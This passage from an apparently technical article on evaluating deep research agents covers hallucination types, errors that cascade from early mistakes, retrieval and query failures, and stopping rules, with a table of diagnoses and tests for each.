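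Luna was the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and most of the severe failures involved sports, so the rates may not hold for a deep research agent on a stronger model. The experiment is easy to copy. An evaluator can take the questions that an agent got wrong after finding the right page, put that page in the prompt and see how many answers change.

Long runs have a further problem, which is that early findings influence the later steps. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the plans, searches and summaries of six deep research agents for four kinds of hallucination:

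- The agent makes a claim that its sources don't support, or cites the wrong source.
- It overlooks relevant material that it has retrieved.
- Its plan misreads the user's request or leaves part of it out.
- It bases a later step on an earlier mistake.

The last kind was rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps in the five agents whose plans were visible. But in Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. For example, if an agent wrongly notes that the Larkfield Bridge reopened in 2025, it may spend its next ten searches looking for reports of the opening. Those searches would look like effort in the trajectory, but they could not correct the mistake unless the agent went back to the original claim.

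The agents also used much less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when the later results were more relevant. This could explain why extra rounds sometimes add evidence without improving the answer. The researchers chose 100 tasks that were especially likely to cause hallucinations, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

### Choosing a repair

An evaluator can usually find the main problem by sorting 50 to 100 wrong answers by where each run went wrong. For each diagnosis, the table gives a test that takes less work than rebuilding the agent.

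| What the trajectories show | What to improve | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No gold document appears | Queries, or the retriever | Run a stronger agent's queries through the same retriever |
| A gold document appears, but the agent doesn't open it | Choice of pages to read | Put the page in the prompt |
| The agent opens it and still answers wrongly | Reading and reasoning | Give the model only the labelled documents |
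| The right answer is available long before the run ends | Stopping rule | Ask for an answer after every search |
| The agent gives up before finding evidence | Stopping rule | Make it continue for a few more rounds |

Better queries would help most of the agents that Liu and Zhu tested. All six used the same retriever, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference came from their queries. A better retriever might still help all of them.

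In one case, a question gave clues to a US state and asked for its state bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho and answered "mountain bluebird". Both made nearly the same number of searches (38 and 37), so a larger search budget wasn't the obvious fix for GLM 5.1, which needed to question its first interpretation.

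The evaluator should also check for broken tool calls before concluding that the queries were poor. Tongyi DeepResearch sent some queries as lists to a tool that accepted only single strings, and about one in nine of its searches never reached the retriever.

The simplest way to improve reading is to make the agent open a page before it cites it. Repeating the question is also easy and can help. When Walters and colleagues restated the full prompt after each page a model opened, the models corrected only 41 of 157 failed checks.

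A stopping rule has to distinguish an agent that has finished from one that is stuck. In *KARL* (2026), an agent found the answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. On another question, which needed arithmetic with sports statistics, it stopped after 13 queries without an answer. A lower cap on searches would have saved money on the first question but would not have helped the agent answer the second.

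Soudani and colleagues built a controller that tracks how much of the question the agent has covered and whether its searches still return new documents. It can then tell the agent to continue, change direction or stop. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cut searches by 14 per question and raised accuracy by 3%, on average.

Wrong runs are often long because the agent is still looking for evidence it hasn't found. Liu and Zhu found that wrong runs lasted 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and that no gold document had appeared in about half or more of them. Stopping such a run early saves money but leaves the user without an answer, so the rule should first make the agent try a different line of search.
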